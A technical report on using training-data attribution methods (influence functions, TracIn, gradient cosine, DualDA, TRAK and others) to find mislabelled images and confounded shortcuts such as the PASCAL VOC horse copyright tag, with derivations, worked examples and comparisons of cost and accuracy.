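# Using training-data attribution to find mislabelled examples and confounded shortcuts in image datasets

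## The two faults, and why to look for them through the training images

Training-data attribution methods score each training example by its effect on a machine-learning model's output. Researchers use the scores to explain predictions and to find faults in the data. This report covers two faults in data for image classification, where a model learns to sort pictures into classes such as "horse" and "car". Some images have the wrong label, and others have the right label but share a background or mark that the model learns to use instead of the object.

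Suppose somebody writes a 9 with a loop that does not quite close, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, labels it as a 4. Training then pushes the model towards answering "4" for a picture of a 9. Anyone who opens the image can see that the label is wrong, and changing one entry in the label file fixes it.

The other fault appeared in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with an older technique, Fisher vectors, which condenses the local texture of an image into a long list of statistics for a linear classifier. The two looked about equally good on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vectors. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks true horse images above the rest. But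 the Fisher-vector classifier was responding mostly to a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the image.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about one fifth of the horse pictures carry the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction considerably but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags, so a good test score did not reveal that the classifier relied on them.

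### A wrong label and a misleading pattern

A mislabelled image is a training image whose recorded class is not its true class. The fault is in the individual image and does not depend on the model trained on it. The tagged horse photographs are all labelled correctly, since each one shows a horse, but the pattern of tags across the class is a fault.

A *shortcut* usually means a feature that the model relies on and that occurs with a class in the training data without being part of it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "spurious correlation" for the link in the data between an irrelevant feature and the label, and "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that link. By this definition, the horse tag was a shortcut for the Fisher vectors but not for the neural network, although both had learned from PASCAL VOC photographs. Other deep networks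 do sometimes rely on such marks. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues trained a deep anomaly detector to treat horses as the anomaly, and on some images it responded to the watermark rather than the animal. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network that ignored the horse tag used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image border, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes.

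Spurious correlations also differ in where they come from. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so any fair sample of bird photographs will contain that link. A photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures comes from the way somebody collected the data. The horse tag is also a result of data collection, and using a different source of horse photographs would probably have removed it.

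A mislabelled image stands out from its class while a tagged horse blends into it, which matters to anyone searching a dataset. Deleting one tagged horse has little effect, because the model still learns the same association from the others. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note that the effect of a group of related training examples is often much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A method that scores images one at a time can therefore underestimate the effect of a shared fault.

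### What would the model have predicted without this image?

A training set pairs each image with a recorded label. Given an image, a classifier outputs a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to one. The loss measures how badly they fit the recorded label. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded class. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. The gradient of the loss on one image lists how fast that loss would change with each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

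The residual is the list of predicted probabilities minus the label, where the label is a list with a one for the recorded class and zeros elsewhere. For the 9 recorded as a 4, a model that has not yet fitted the image might assign probability 0.90 to "9" and 0.05 to "4". The loss is then −ln 0.05, about 3.0, and the residual is +0.90 for "9" and −0.95 for "4". For a clean 9 with probability 0.98 on "9", the loss is 0.02 and the residual for "9" is −0.02. With this loss, the residual is also the gradient with respect to the raw class scores, which the model converts into probabilities. An image whose recorded label gets a low predicted probability therefore tends to produce a large gradient with respect to the parameters.

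Like the clean 9, a tagged horse has a residual close to zero, because the model confidently predicts "horse" and that matches the label. Sorting the training set from highest to lowest loss would put the tagged horses near the bottom.

Attribution methods start from a different question: what would the model have predicted without this image? Write $\theta$ for the parameters after training on everything, $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training on everything except image $z_i$, and $L$ for the loss. The effect of $z_i$ on some image $z$ is then

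$$L(z;\theta_{-i}) - L(z;\theta).$$

If the difference is positive, leaving $z_i$ out raises the loss on $z$, and $z_i$ is a supporting image for $z$. If it is negative, $z_i$ is harmful. An influence score is an attribution method's estimate of this effect, or of something close to it.

There are two ways to use the question, each suited to a different fault. One is to let $z$ be the training image itself, which gives its self-influence. This picks out wrong labels, as some invented numbers illustrate. With the bad 9 in the training set, a large network may partly memorise it and give "4" a probability of 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. Without it, thousands of ordinary 9s determine the answer, the probability of "4" falls to 0.01 and the loss rises to 4.61, so the self-influence is 4.10. For a clean 9, leaving the image out might lower the probability of "9" from 0.99 to 0.98, a self-influence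 of about 0.01. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) similarly explains that the rest of the data already supports a clean example, while the model has to adjust to fit a mislabelled one. Correctly labelled outliers require the same adjustment, so a high score is a reason to check an image but doesn't prove that its label is wrong.

The other way is to let $z$ be a test image, preferably one that the model gets wrong. For the Ferrari with the pasted tag, one would look for the training images that pushed the model towards "horse", and hope to find tagged horses. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the label used for the test image doesn't have to be the true one. Tagged horses should come out as supporting images if the Ferrari is labelled "horse", and as harmful ones if it is labelled "car".

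Answering the question exactly requires retraining the model once for each image left out, which means 55,000 times for a typical MNIST training set. Practical methods estimate the answer, many of them from gradients. The best-known estimate is a formula called the influence function.

### Why a map of important pixels is not enough

The more familiar way to inspect an image classifier is to draw a map over the input, marking the pixels that counted most towards the prediction. Such maps are useful; Bach and colleagues used them to find the horse tag.

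These maps do badly at exposing wrong labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) flipped 10% of the labels in a training set of 8,600 bird and dog photographs and trained a small convolutional network, a common type of neural network for images, to tell the two apart. Its test accuracy was 88%, against 94% with clean labels. For individual mislabelled images, they then compared maps from a model trained with the wrong label on that image and a model trained with the right one. If maps could expose a wrong label, the two versions should differ. On a standard index of visual similarity, where identical pictures score 1, the two versions scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every mapping method tested. A rule of thumb in the group's later work counts anything above 0.75 as high, and two random images typically score far below 0.1.

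This is roughly what one should expect. A map shows which part of the picture drove the prediction. In a photograph of a bird labelled "dog", that part is still the bird, and the label is not in the picture for the map to highlight.

The maps did better with a planted shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting model classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the background. But in a study with 54 participants, the median willingness to recommend a dog-breed classifier that relied on backgrounds was still 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, depending on the type of map. Participants rejected a model trained on random labels more firmly, but mostly because of its predictions.

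A map can also mark only what is in the image being inspected. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment designed around this limit. The experimenters put a red square in the corner of training images of sheep but not in any validation or test image, so no map of a test image could show the square. When they ordered the training images by how closely their gradients aligned with a test image's gradient, sheep with the red square ranked highest.

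An appendix to the birds-and-dogs paper tests influence rankings on both faults. For 50 mislabelled images, an inspector going down the self-influence ranking had to check 11% of the training set on average. For 50 inputs with a planted background, 91% of the top 1% of training images were also "spurious". The second result is weaker than it sounds because background and class coincided completely in the main experiment, so a ranking that merely favoured images of the same class could score just as well. The paper calls for much more testing before anyone relies on either result.

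The group's follow-up gives a stronger reason for caution. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would alert someone who did not know what to look for. Both pixel maps and influence rankings failed. Among 200 participants, those who were not warned about possible spurious signals did not reliably reject the faulty models with any of the methods. Part of the numerical result for rankings may come from the measure, which recorded only whether the top training images shared the test image's class and so could not detect a tag. But the participants worked from the explanations directly and did no better. The paper's practical advice is to compute the ranking for a test image that contains the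 suspected mark. Looking through the training images shows an inspector more, but the inspector still has to choose a revealing test image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

### Measuring a ranking with planted faults

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced the approach in its current form. Statisticians had studied since the 1970s how much a single data point can change a fitted regression. Koh and Liang extended the calculation to modern machine learning, including neural networks, and proposed self-influence for deciding which labels a person should check first. They tested this idea on e-mail rather than images. They flipped a random 10% of the labels on 4,147 training messages from the Enron spam collection, trained a simple linear classifier, and simulated an inspector who works down a ranking and corrects each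 flipped label. Over 40 repeats, the inspector repaired the data with fewer checks when ranking by influence than when ranking by training loss or checking at random.

This is a planted-fault test, in which researchers insert errors at known locations and measure how well a ranking recovers them. Work on images has kept this method. For example, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) mislabels 10% of the training data, computes self-influence for 5,000 of the training images, sorts the images by that value, and scores the order. *f-INE* (2025) reports the same kind of test on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong.

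Suppose a set of 10,000 images contains 1,000 flipped labels, and an inspector who checks the top 1,000 of the ranking finds 800 of them. The usual measures are:

- **Precision**, the share of flagged images that are faulty: here 80%. Checking at random would give 10%.
- **Recall**, the share of faulty images that the inspector has found: also 80% here. Papers often plot it as a curve, showing the share of errors found after inspecting the top k% of the ranking. The curve has a ceiling. With 10% of labels wrong, nobody can find more than half of the errors in the top 5%.
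- **AUC**, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty image ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Precision is hard to interpret without knowing the share of faulty images in the whole set. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that 91% of the 100 top-ranked images in a run on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, had corrupted labels. However, 49.4% of all the ranked images also had corrupted labels, so the error rate in the top 100 was only about 1.84 times the overall rate.

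AUC does not depend on that share, so it can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a cut-off flags 80% of faulty images and 5% of sound ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, it flags 800 faulty images and 450 sound ones, a precision of 64%. If only 100 are wrong, it flags 80 faulty images and 495 sound ones, and precision falls to 14% with no change in AUC. Precision is likely to drop by a similar amount when a method moves from a benchmark with 10% planted errors to a carefully annotated dataset.

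Adding a mark to the data does not guarantee that the model will use it as a shortcut, so researchers who plant one also have to test whether the model relies on it. In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues added the mark to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the marked class. They treated a model as relying on the mark only if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every mark and class.

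The main weakness of most label tests is that the planted errors are random. *Integrated Influence* (2025), which flips 10% of the labels in samples of 1,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, explains that this makes the errors easier to find. Random errors have little in common, so the model learns each wrong label only from the mislabelled image itself. A random flip is as likely to turn a 9 into a 0 as into a 4, whereas human annotators tend to make mistakes on hard images. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes label errors in medical imaging to the complexity of diagnosis. If an annotator labels every open-looped 9 as a 4, the model can learn the wrong label for one of these images from the others. Leaving one out then changes little, so its self-influence falls, and the ranking may miss the errors that a real dataset is most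 likely to contain.

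## Computing an influence score for every training image

### Retraining without one image

Leave-one-out retraining measures a training image's effect directly, by retraining the model from scratch without that image and comparing the two models' losses on test images. Each retrained model can be used with any number of test images, but a separate one is required for every training image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at ten minutes per training run on a graphics processor (GPU), scoring all of them would take 347 days.

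The results would also be noisy. Removing one image out of 50,000 usually changes the loss very little, and the loss can differ more between two runs on identical data, because each run starts from different random parameters and shuffles the images differently.

The estimates below need far fewer trained models, often just one. In their formulas, $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on image $z$ with respect to the trained model's parameters $\theta$.

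### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an image from the effect of changing its weight very slightly. Write $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j L(z_j;\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n$ training images, and suppose that the trained parameters $\theta$ minimise it. Now give image $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, and let $\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_i;\theta)$ instead. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

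$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

For a small $\epsilon$, the new parameters are close to the old ones. Since $\nabla R(\theta)$ is zero, the first term is approximately $H(\theta_\epsilon - \theta)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, called the Hessian. The second term is approximately $\epsilon\, g(z_i)$. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

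$$\theta_\epsilon - \theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g(z_i).$$

Each image has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z_i$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the test gradient gives the change in the test loss:

$$L(z;\theta_{-i}) - L(z;\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g(z)^\top H^{-1} g(z_i).$$

A positive value marks a supporting image. Many papers, including *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, instead measure the effect of giving the image more weight, so their formula has a minus sign in front and no $1/n$, and a positive value marks a harmful image.

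The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. Let the parameter be the mean of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, and let the loss be half the squared distance from it. The Hessian is then 1 and the gradient on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts the mean by −6/5, or −1.2. The true shift is −1.5. With $n$ numbers, the estimate is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true shift, so the error would be negligible with 50,000 numbers.

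The Hessian of a network's training loss has one row and one column per parameter and describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian enlarges the part along directions where the loss is nearly flat and shrinks the part along directions where it curves sharply. Moving the parameters in a flat direction barely changes the total loss on the other images, so removing one image can shift the parameters a long way in that direction.

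The Hessian of a network with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. ResNet-50, a common image network, has about 25.6 million parameters, so its Hessian would fill about 2.6 petabytes at four bytes per entry. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls the inversion infeasible for all but the smallest networks.

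The derivation also assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which is rarely true of a neural network. People stop training early, and the loss surface has many minima. Some directions then have zero or negative curvature, so the inverse Hessian either does not exist or has the wrong sign in those directions.

Two changes make the calculation stable. The first replaces $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which is the curvature if the network's outputs depended linearly on its parameters. For the usual classification loss, $G$ has no negative curvature. The second change, called damping, adds a small number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of $G$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the inverse matrix multiplies a component along a direction of curvature 0.001 by about 9.9 instead of 1,000, while the multiplier for a direction of curvature 10 hardly changes.

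Damping acts like a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, so the damped score no longer estimates the effect of removing a training image alone. The user also has to choose $\lambda$. If it is very large, the curvature has almost no effect and the score is nearly proportional to $g(z)^\top g(z_i)$, the dot product of the two gradients.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

An algorithm called LiSSA computes the product $v = (G+\lambda I)^{-1} g(z)$ without ever building the matrix. It relies on the fact that multiplying a curvature matrix by a vector costs only about as much as computing a gradient or two. For a single number $h$, the method amounts to the series

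$$\frac{1}{h} = \alpha\left[1 + (1-\alpha h) + (1-\alpha h)^2 + \dots\right],$$

with a step size $\alpha$ small enough for the terms to shrink. LiSSA does the same with matrices and estimates the curvature from a small batch of images at each step. For $h = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, ten terms are plenty. For $h = 0.001$ the terms shrink by only 0.1% each time, which is why LiSSA often needs thousands of steps on a network with many flat directions.

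Once $v$ is known for a test image, scoring the training set takes one dot product per training image. Self-influence takes more computation because each training image serves as its own test image and needs its own $v$. In *DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025) ran LiSSA on the animal photographs in Animals with Attributes 2, using only the last layer of a ResNet-50. One test image took 35 minutes, and they estimated that self-influence for the whole training set would take roughly a year. They followed Koh and Liang's advice to run more steps than there are training images, so a less careful run with fewer steps would be faster.

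The crudest way to simplify the matrix itself is to keep only its diagonal. Applying the inverse then means dividing each entry of the gradient by the corresponding diagonal entry, and storage falls from $p^2$ numbers to $p$. This ignores all interactions between parameters, even though a change in one weight of a network can often be offset by changes in others.

Another option is to treat everything below the last layer as fixed. If the last layer turns 512 features into ten class scores, it has 5,120 weights, and its Hessian takes up about 105 megabytes, which is small enough to invert directly. However, the score then misses any effect an image had on the features.

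Last-layer gradients also have a convenient form. Let $f$ be the features that the network computes for the test image and $r$ its residual, and let $f_i$ and $r_i$ be the same for the training image. The last-layer gradient is the residual times the features, and so

$$g(z)^\top g(z_i) = (r^\top r_i)\,(f^\top f_i).$$

The first factor compares the model's errors on the two images, and the second measures how similar their features are. Suppose the model gives a test image of a 9 probability 0.70 for "4" and 0.30 for "9", so its residuals are +0.70 for "4" and −0.70 for "9". The badly written 9 labelled "4" has residuals of −0.95 for "4" and +0.90 for "9", so the dot product of the two images' residuals is about −1.3. If their features are similar, the training image has a harmful influence. A clean 9 with probability 0.98 for "9" and 0.02 for "4" gives +0.028, so it supports the test image,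 but with about one forty-sixth of the weight.

Kronecker-factored approximations keep all the layers. They ignore interactions between layers and approximate the curvature within each layer using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. Inverting the small matrices gives the inverse of the whole approximated block.

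This works if the inputs and the output gradients vary independently of each other, which is only roughly true. EK-FAC, an improved version, keeps the directions that the two matrices define but measures the curvature along each direction from the data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* argues that EK-FAC should have a much smaller error than LiSSA on large models, though the argument assumes that EK-FAC gets those directions right. EK-FAC is also much more practical than LiSSA for self-influence, because it is fitted only once and each new image then takes little compute.

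### TracIn: adding up the training steps

Influence functions use only the finished model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows the model through training instead. Suppose training uses one image at a time. Each step changes the loss on the test image a little, and TracIn credits that change to the image used in the step. The credits add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss over training.

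In this form, the method would require choosing the test images before training and measuring their loss at every step. An approximation avoids this. A step on image $z_i$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\, g(z_i)$, so it lowers the test loss by about $\eta\, g(z)^\top g(z_i)$. The practical version evaluates this only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

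$$\text{TracIn}(z_i, z) = \sum_k \eta_k\, g_k(z)^\top g_k(z_i),$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient at checkpoint $k$. A positive value marks a supporting image.

The formula assumes that training uses plain gradient descent with small steps, keeps the learning rate constant between checkpoints, and uses each image once between consecutive checkpoints. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, need a different formula. Garima and colleagues checked the small-step assumption on an MNIST network with 240,000 parameters. The estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 over 100 random test images.

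The choice of checkpoints matters more. Late in training, the loss is nearly flat and the gradients are small. In the MNIST run, a single checkpoint from the middle matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. On CIFAR-10, different checkpoints brought different mislabelled classes to the top, with more deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more trucks at epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results to using the learning rates, so somebody who did not record the rates can still use the method.

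TracIn doesn't require a Hessian, but it requires a gradient for every training image at every checkpoint. Random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix, shortens the gradients while roughly preserving their dot products. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, Garima and colleagues reduced each last-layer gradient to 1,472 numbers. At four bytes per number, the reduced gradients take up about 7.5 gigabytes per checkpoint, compared with about 10 terabytes for the full last-layer gradients.

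TracIn and leave-one-out retraining can give different scores because they measure different things. If a training set contains ten copies of one photograph, deleting one copy barely changes the model, so that copy's leave-one-out effect is close to zero. TracIn still scores each copy by the training steps that used it. TracIn also counts only the immediate effect of each step, not how that step changes later ones.

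### Gradient cosine similarity

A simpler score uses only the final model and takes the dot product of the two gradients, with no sum over checkpoints. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients then gives their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(z_i, z) = \frac{g(z)^\top g(z_i)}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g(z_i)\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between a training image's gradient and the test image's gradient runs from −1 to 1 and is positive for supporting images. Suppose a model has two parameters and the test gradient is (0.6, 0.8). A training image with gradient (3, 0) has a dot product of 1.8 with the test gradient, while one with gradient (0.03, 0.04) has a dot product of only 0.05. Their cosines are 0.6 and 1.0, so the second image now ranks higher, because its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient, even though it is small.

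The dot product is a raw-gradient score and the cosine is a normalised one, a difference that matters when choosing a score for a particular fault. Unlike the dot product, the cosine does not estimate the effect of removing an image from training, because it ignores the magnitude of the image's gradient. It also cannot rank images by self-influence, because every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself.

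### Replacing the last layer

Surrogate methods replace the network's last layer with a model simple enough for its output to split exactly into contributions from the training images. The rest of the network is unchanged and turns each image into a list of features $f$. The original last layer computes the score for each class $c$ as $w_c^\top f$, where $w_c$ is the list of weights for that class.

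The representer-point method retrains this layer with the usual loss plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the size of all its weights $W$. At the minimum, the pull of the penalty on each $w_c$ balances the pull of the training images:

$$2\lambda w_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_{ic} f_i = 0,$$

where $r_{ic}$ is the residual of training image $i$ for class $c$. Solving for $w_c$ and multiplying by the features of a test image gives

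$$w_c^\top f = \sum_i \left(-\frac{r_{ic}}{2\lambda n}\right) f_i^\top f.$$

Each term in the sum is the score of one training image. The residual for a training image's own class is negative, so the image raises that class's score for any test image with similar features. This decomposition holds only if the retraining reaches the minimum. Garima and colleagues object that reaching it requires a complicated optimiser that uses a lot of memory, and that the method explains a class score rather than the loss.

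With the usual loss no residual is ever exactly zero, since no predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1, and every training image therefore gets a non-zero coefficient. DualDA, the method that Yolcu and colleagues introduced, avoids this by using a support vector machine as the last layer. A support vector machine tries to make the score of the recorded class exceed every other class score by at least 1. It chooses the weights by minimising

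$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the amount by which image $i$ falls short of that margin and $C$ sets the price of falling short. The solution again has the form $w_c = \sum_i \lambda_{ic} f_i$, and the influence score for class $c$ is $\lambda_{ic}\, f_i^\top f$.

Suppose a photograph of a horse scores 3.2 for "horse" and 1.5 for "car", its closest competitor. The gap of 1.7 exceeds the required margin of 1, so $\xi_i$ is zero and stays zero if the weights move slightly. The image therefore does not affect the weights, and its coefficients are zero for every class. Suppose the badly written 9 scores 0.8 for its recorded class "4" and 1.1 for "9". It falls short of the margin by 1.3, so its coefficient is $+C$ for "4", $-C$ for "9" and zero for the other classes. Images exactly on the margin get values in between. The images with non-zero coefficients are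 the support vectors, and in a well-fitted model most images are not support vectors.

$C$ controls how many training images miss the margin. When $C$ is small, the penalty for missing it is light, so the weights stay small and many images miss. Only the difficult images miss when $C$ is large. On Animals with Attributes 2 with $C = 0.1$, essentially all of the attribution for a typical test image came from 0.1% of the training images. A short list is easy to read, but it can leave out most of the images that share a fault.

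DualDA is also closely related to influence functions. Yolcu and colleagues prove that its scores equal the effect of slightly reducing an image's weight in the support vector machine, except for images exactly on the margin. The penalty $\frac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ makes the Hessian equal to the identity matrix, so the calculation doesn't require a Hessian inversion.

These scores describe the replacement model, not the original network. Yolcu and colleagues compared the two models' last-layer weights, class scores and predictions, and found high agreement overall for both surrogate methods. Even a perfect match would not show how a training image shaped the features, because both methods take the features as given. Keeping only the largest representer coefficients also produces a sparse score, but when the group did this to match DualDA's sparsity, agreement with the original network fell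 sharply on two of the three datasets.

### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels go back to retraining, but remove many images at once. Researchers draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, train a model on each, and record each model's output $y_j$ for the test image, for example the score of the correct class. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the list of images in the subset:

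$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\sum_{i \in S_j}\beta_i - y_j\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|.$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the influence score of image $i$. If each subset contains half the data and the correct class scores 2.30 on average with the image and 2.10 without it, the coefficient is about 0.20 before the penalty in the last term shrinks it. The penalty also sets small coefficients to exactly zero.

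Datamodels need no gradients and do not assume that training reached a minimum, but they do assume that the effects of training images are additive. Their main drawback is that an accurate regression requires training thousands of models, although the same models can be reused for every test image. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats datamodels as a standard of accuracy that usually takes too much computation to use.

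Their own method, TRAK, replaces most of the retraining with a formula from logistic regression, a simple linear classifier for which statisticians have long had a good estimate of the leave-one-out effect. It has five steps:

1. Approximate the network's output by a linear function of its parameters around the trained model. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients of the output.
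2. Shorten each gradient from $p$ numbers to $k$ by random projection. Call the result $\phi(z)$.
3. Apply the leave-one-out formula. With $\Phi$ for the matrix of all the shortened training gradients and $p_i$ for the probability of the recorded class, the score is

$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

4. Repeat for several models trained on different random subsets and average. The averaging covers the $(1-p_i)$ terms and the rest of the formula separately, before multiplying them.
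5. Set small scores to zero.

The formula in step 3 looks much like an influence function, with a test gradient, an inverse matrix and a training gradient. The factor $1-p_i$ is the size of the residual for the recorded class. Yolcu and colleagues describe TRAK with a single model as an influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix. The random projection makes the inversion practical, because with $k = 4{,}000$ the matrix has 16 million entries whatever the size of the network. Park and colleagues dropped two terms from the textbook formula after finding that those terms made little difference.

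Park and colleagues tested the scores by adding them up over the images in random subsets and comparing the ranking of these sums with the outputs of models trained on those subsets. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation, and clearly better than TracIn and the influence-function estimates they tried. The result depends on the linear approximation in step 1 and on averaging over several models, so a score from one model should be less reliable. Park and colleagues also found that stopping training early, or using several checkpoints from one run, saves further time with little loss of accuracy.

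For large networks, computing and projecting the gradient of every image takes a lot of processing. *GraSS* (2025) reduces the work by exploiting the many gradient entries that are zero or nearly zero.

### Running times and software

Yolcu and colleagues compared the running times of nine methods on one Nvidia A100 GPU. For 2,000 test images from Animals with Attributes 2, last-layer influence functions computed with LiSSA need almost seven weeks. DualDA takes between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per test image, depending on the dataset. This is up to 4.1 million times faster than LiSSA and up to 11,000 times faster than the fastest influence-function approximation. The journal version, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2025), repeats both figures, but they leave out preparation time. With preparation included, DualDA processes 2,000 test images 175 times faster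 than the fastest approximation on MNIST, 383 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 520 times faster on Animals with Attributes 2. These figures are more useful to anyone who plans to inspect a dataset only once. DualDA also needs 370 to 1,750 times less storage than TracIn.

The table omits constant factors. A positive score marks a supporting image, which for the surrogate methods is an image that raises the score of the class in question.

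| Method | Score | What to store | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $L(z;\theta_{-i}) - L(z;\theta)$ | One model per training image | $n$ extra training runs | Randomness in training does not swamp the effect |
| Influence function | $g(z)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1} g(z_i)$ | Final model; curvature factors for EK-FAC | Multiplying by the inverse | Training ended near a minimum |
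| TracIn | $\sum_k \eta_k\, g_k(z)^\top g_k(z_i)$ | Checkpoints and shortened gradients | One gradient per image per checkpoint | Small steps of plain gradient descent |
| Gradient cosine | Dot product of gradients divided by their lengths | Final model and shortened gradients | One gradient per image | Direction matters and size does not |
| Representer points | $-r_{ic}\, f_i^\top f$ | Features of all training images | Retraining the last layer | New last layer matches the old one |
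| DualDA | $\lambda_{ic}\, f_i^\top f$ | Features of the support vectors | Fitting a support vector machine | New last layer matches the old one |
| Datamodels | Regression coefficient $\beta_i$ | Subsets and model outputs | Thousands of training runs | Effects of images add up |
| TRAK | $\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)(1-p_i)$ | Several models and shortened gradients | A few training runs and one gradient per image per model | Network is nearly linear around the trained parameters |

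Few people need to program these formulas themselves. Captum, a general interpretability library for PyTorch, includes TracIn and a version of influence functions that keeps only the most important directions of curvature. The dattri library provides a common interface to more methods, including several influence-function approximations, TracIn, representer points and TRAK. Quanda is for evaluating scores rather than computing them, and Yolcu and colleagues used it for their comparison. TRAK and DualDA also have their own public code. Sign conventions differ between packages, so it helps to compute the self-influence of a few training images first. It should be positive with any of the gradient formulas in the table, and a negative value means the package uses the opposite sign.

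## Choosing a score that suits the fault

The scores in the table above can rank the same training images very differently, mainly because raw-gradient scores such as the dot product depend on gradient size and normalised scores such as the cosine do not. Mislabelled images usually have large gradients and shortcut images usually have small ones, so a ranking that finds one fault can miss the other almost completely.

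### Residual times features

A classifier's last layer shows why the dot product and cosine of two gradients differ. In that layer, the dot product of the gradients is the dot product of the residuals, $r^\top r_i$, times the dot product of the features, $f^\top f_i$. Each gradient's length is the length of its residual times the length of its feature vector, so dividing by both gradients' lengths gives the cosine between the residuals times the cosine between the features.

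With two classes, the two entries of a residual add up to zero, so every residual lies along the same line and the recorded label alone determines which way it points. The gradient cosine is therefore the cosine between the two images' features, with the sign flipped if their recorded labels differ. It doesn't depend on the model's confidence in the training image.

### A mislabelled cow and a sheep behind a fence

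Suppose a model classifies photographs as cows or sheep. Many sheep in its training set stand behind a wire fence, and the model treats the fence as a sign of a sheep. The test image shows a cow behind such a fence, and the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.1. All feature vectors have length 1, so the feature match $f^\top f_i$ is at most 1.

Image A shows a cow mislabelled as a sheep. The model gives it a 0.1 probability of being a sheep, and its feature match with the test image is 0.2. Image B shows a correctly labelled sheep behind the fence. The model gives it a 0.99 probability of being a sheep, and its feature match is 0.95.

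Written in the order (cow, sheep), the residuals are (−0.9, +0.9) for the test image, (+0.9, −0.9) for A and (+0.01, −0.01) for B. The dot products of the gradients are

$$\text{A: } (-0.81-0.81)\times 0.2 = -0.324$$

$$\text{B: } (-0.009-0.009)\times 0.95 = -0.0171$$

Both images are harmful, but A's score is 19 times larger. An inspector who opens the most harmful images first will therefore see A, a mislabelled cow that has little to do with why the model failed on this test image. Ranking by cosine puts B, the sheep behind the fence, first, because the cosines are −0.2 for A and −0.95 for B. Self-influence, here the dot product of an image's gradient with itself, is 1.62 for A and 0.0002 for B.

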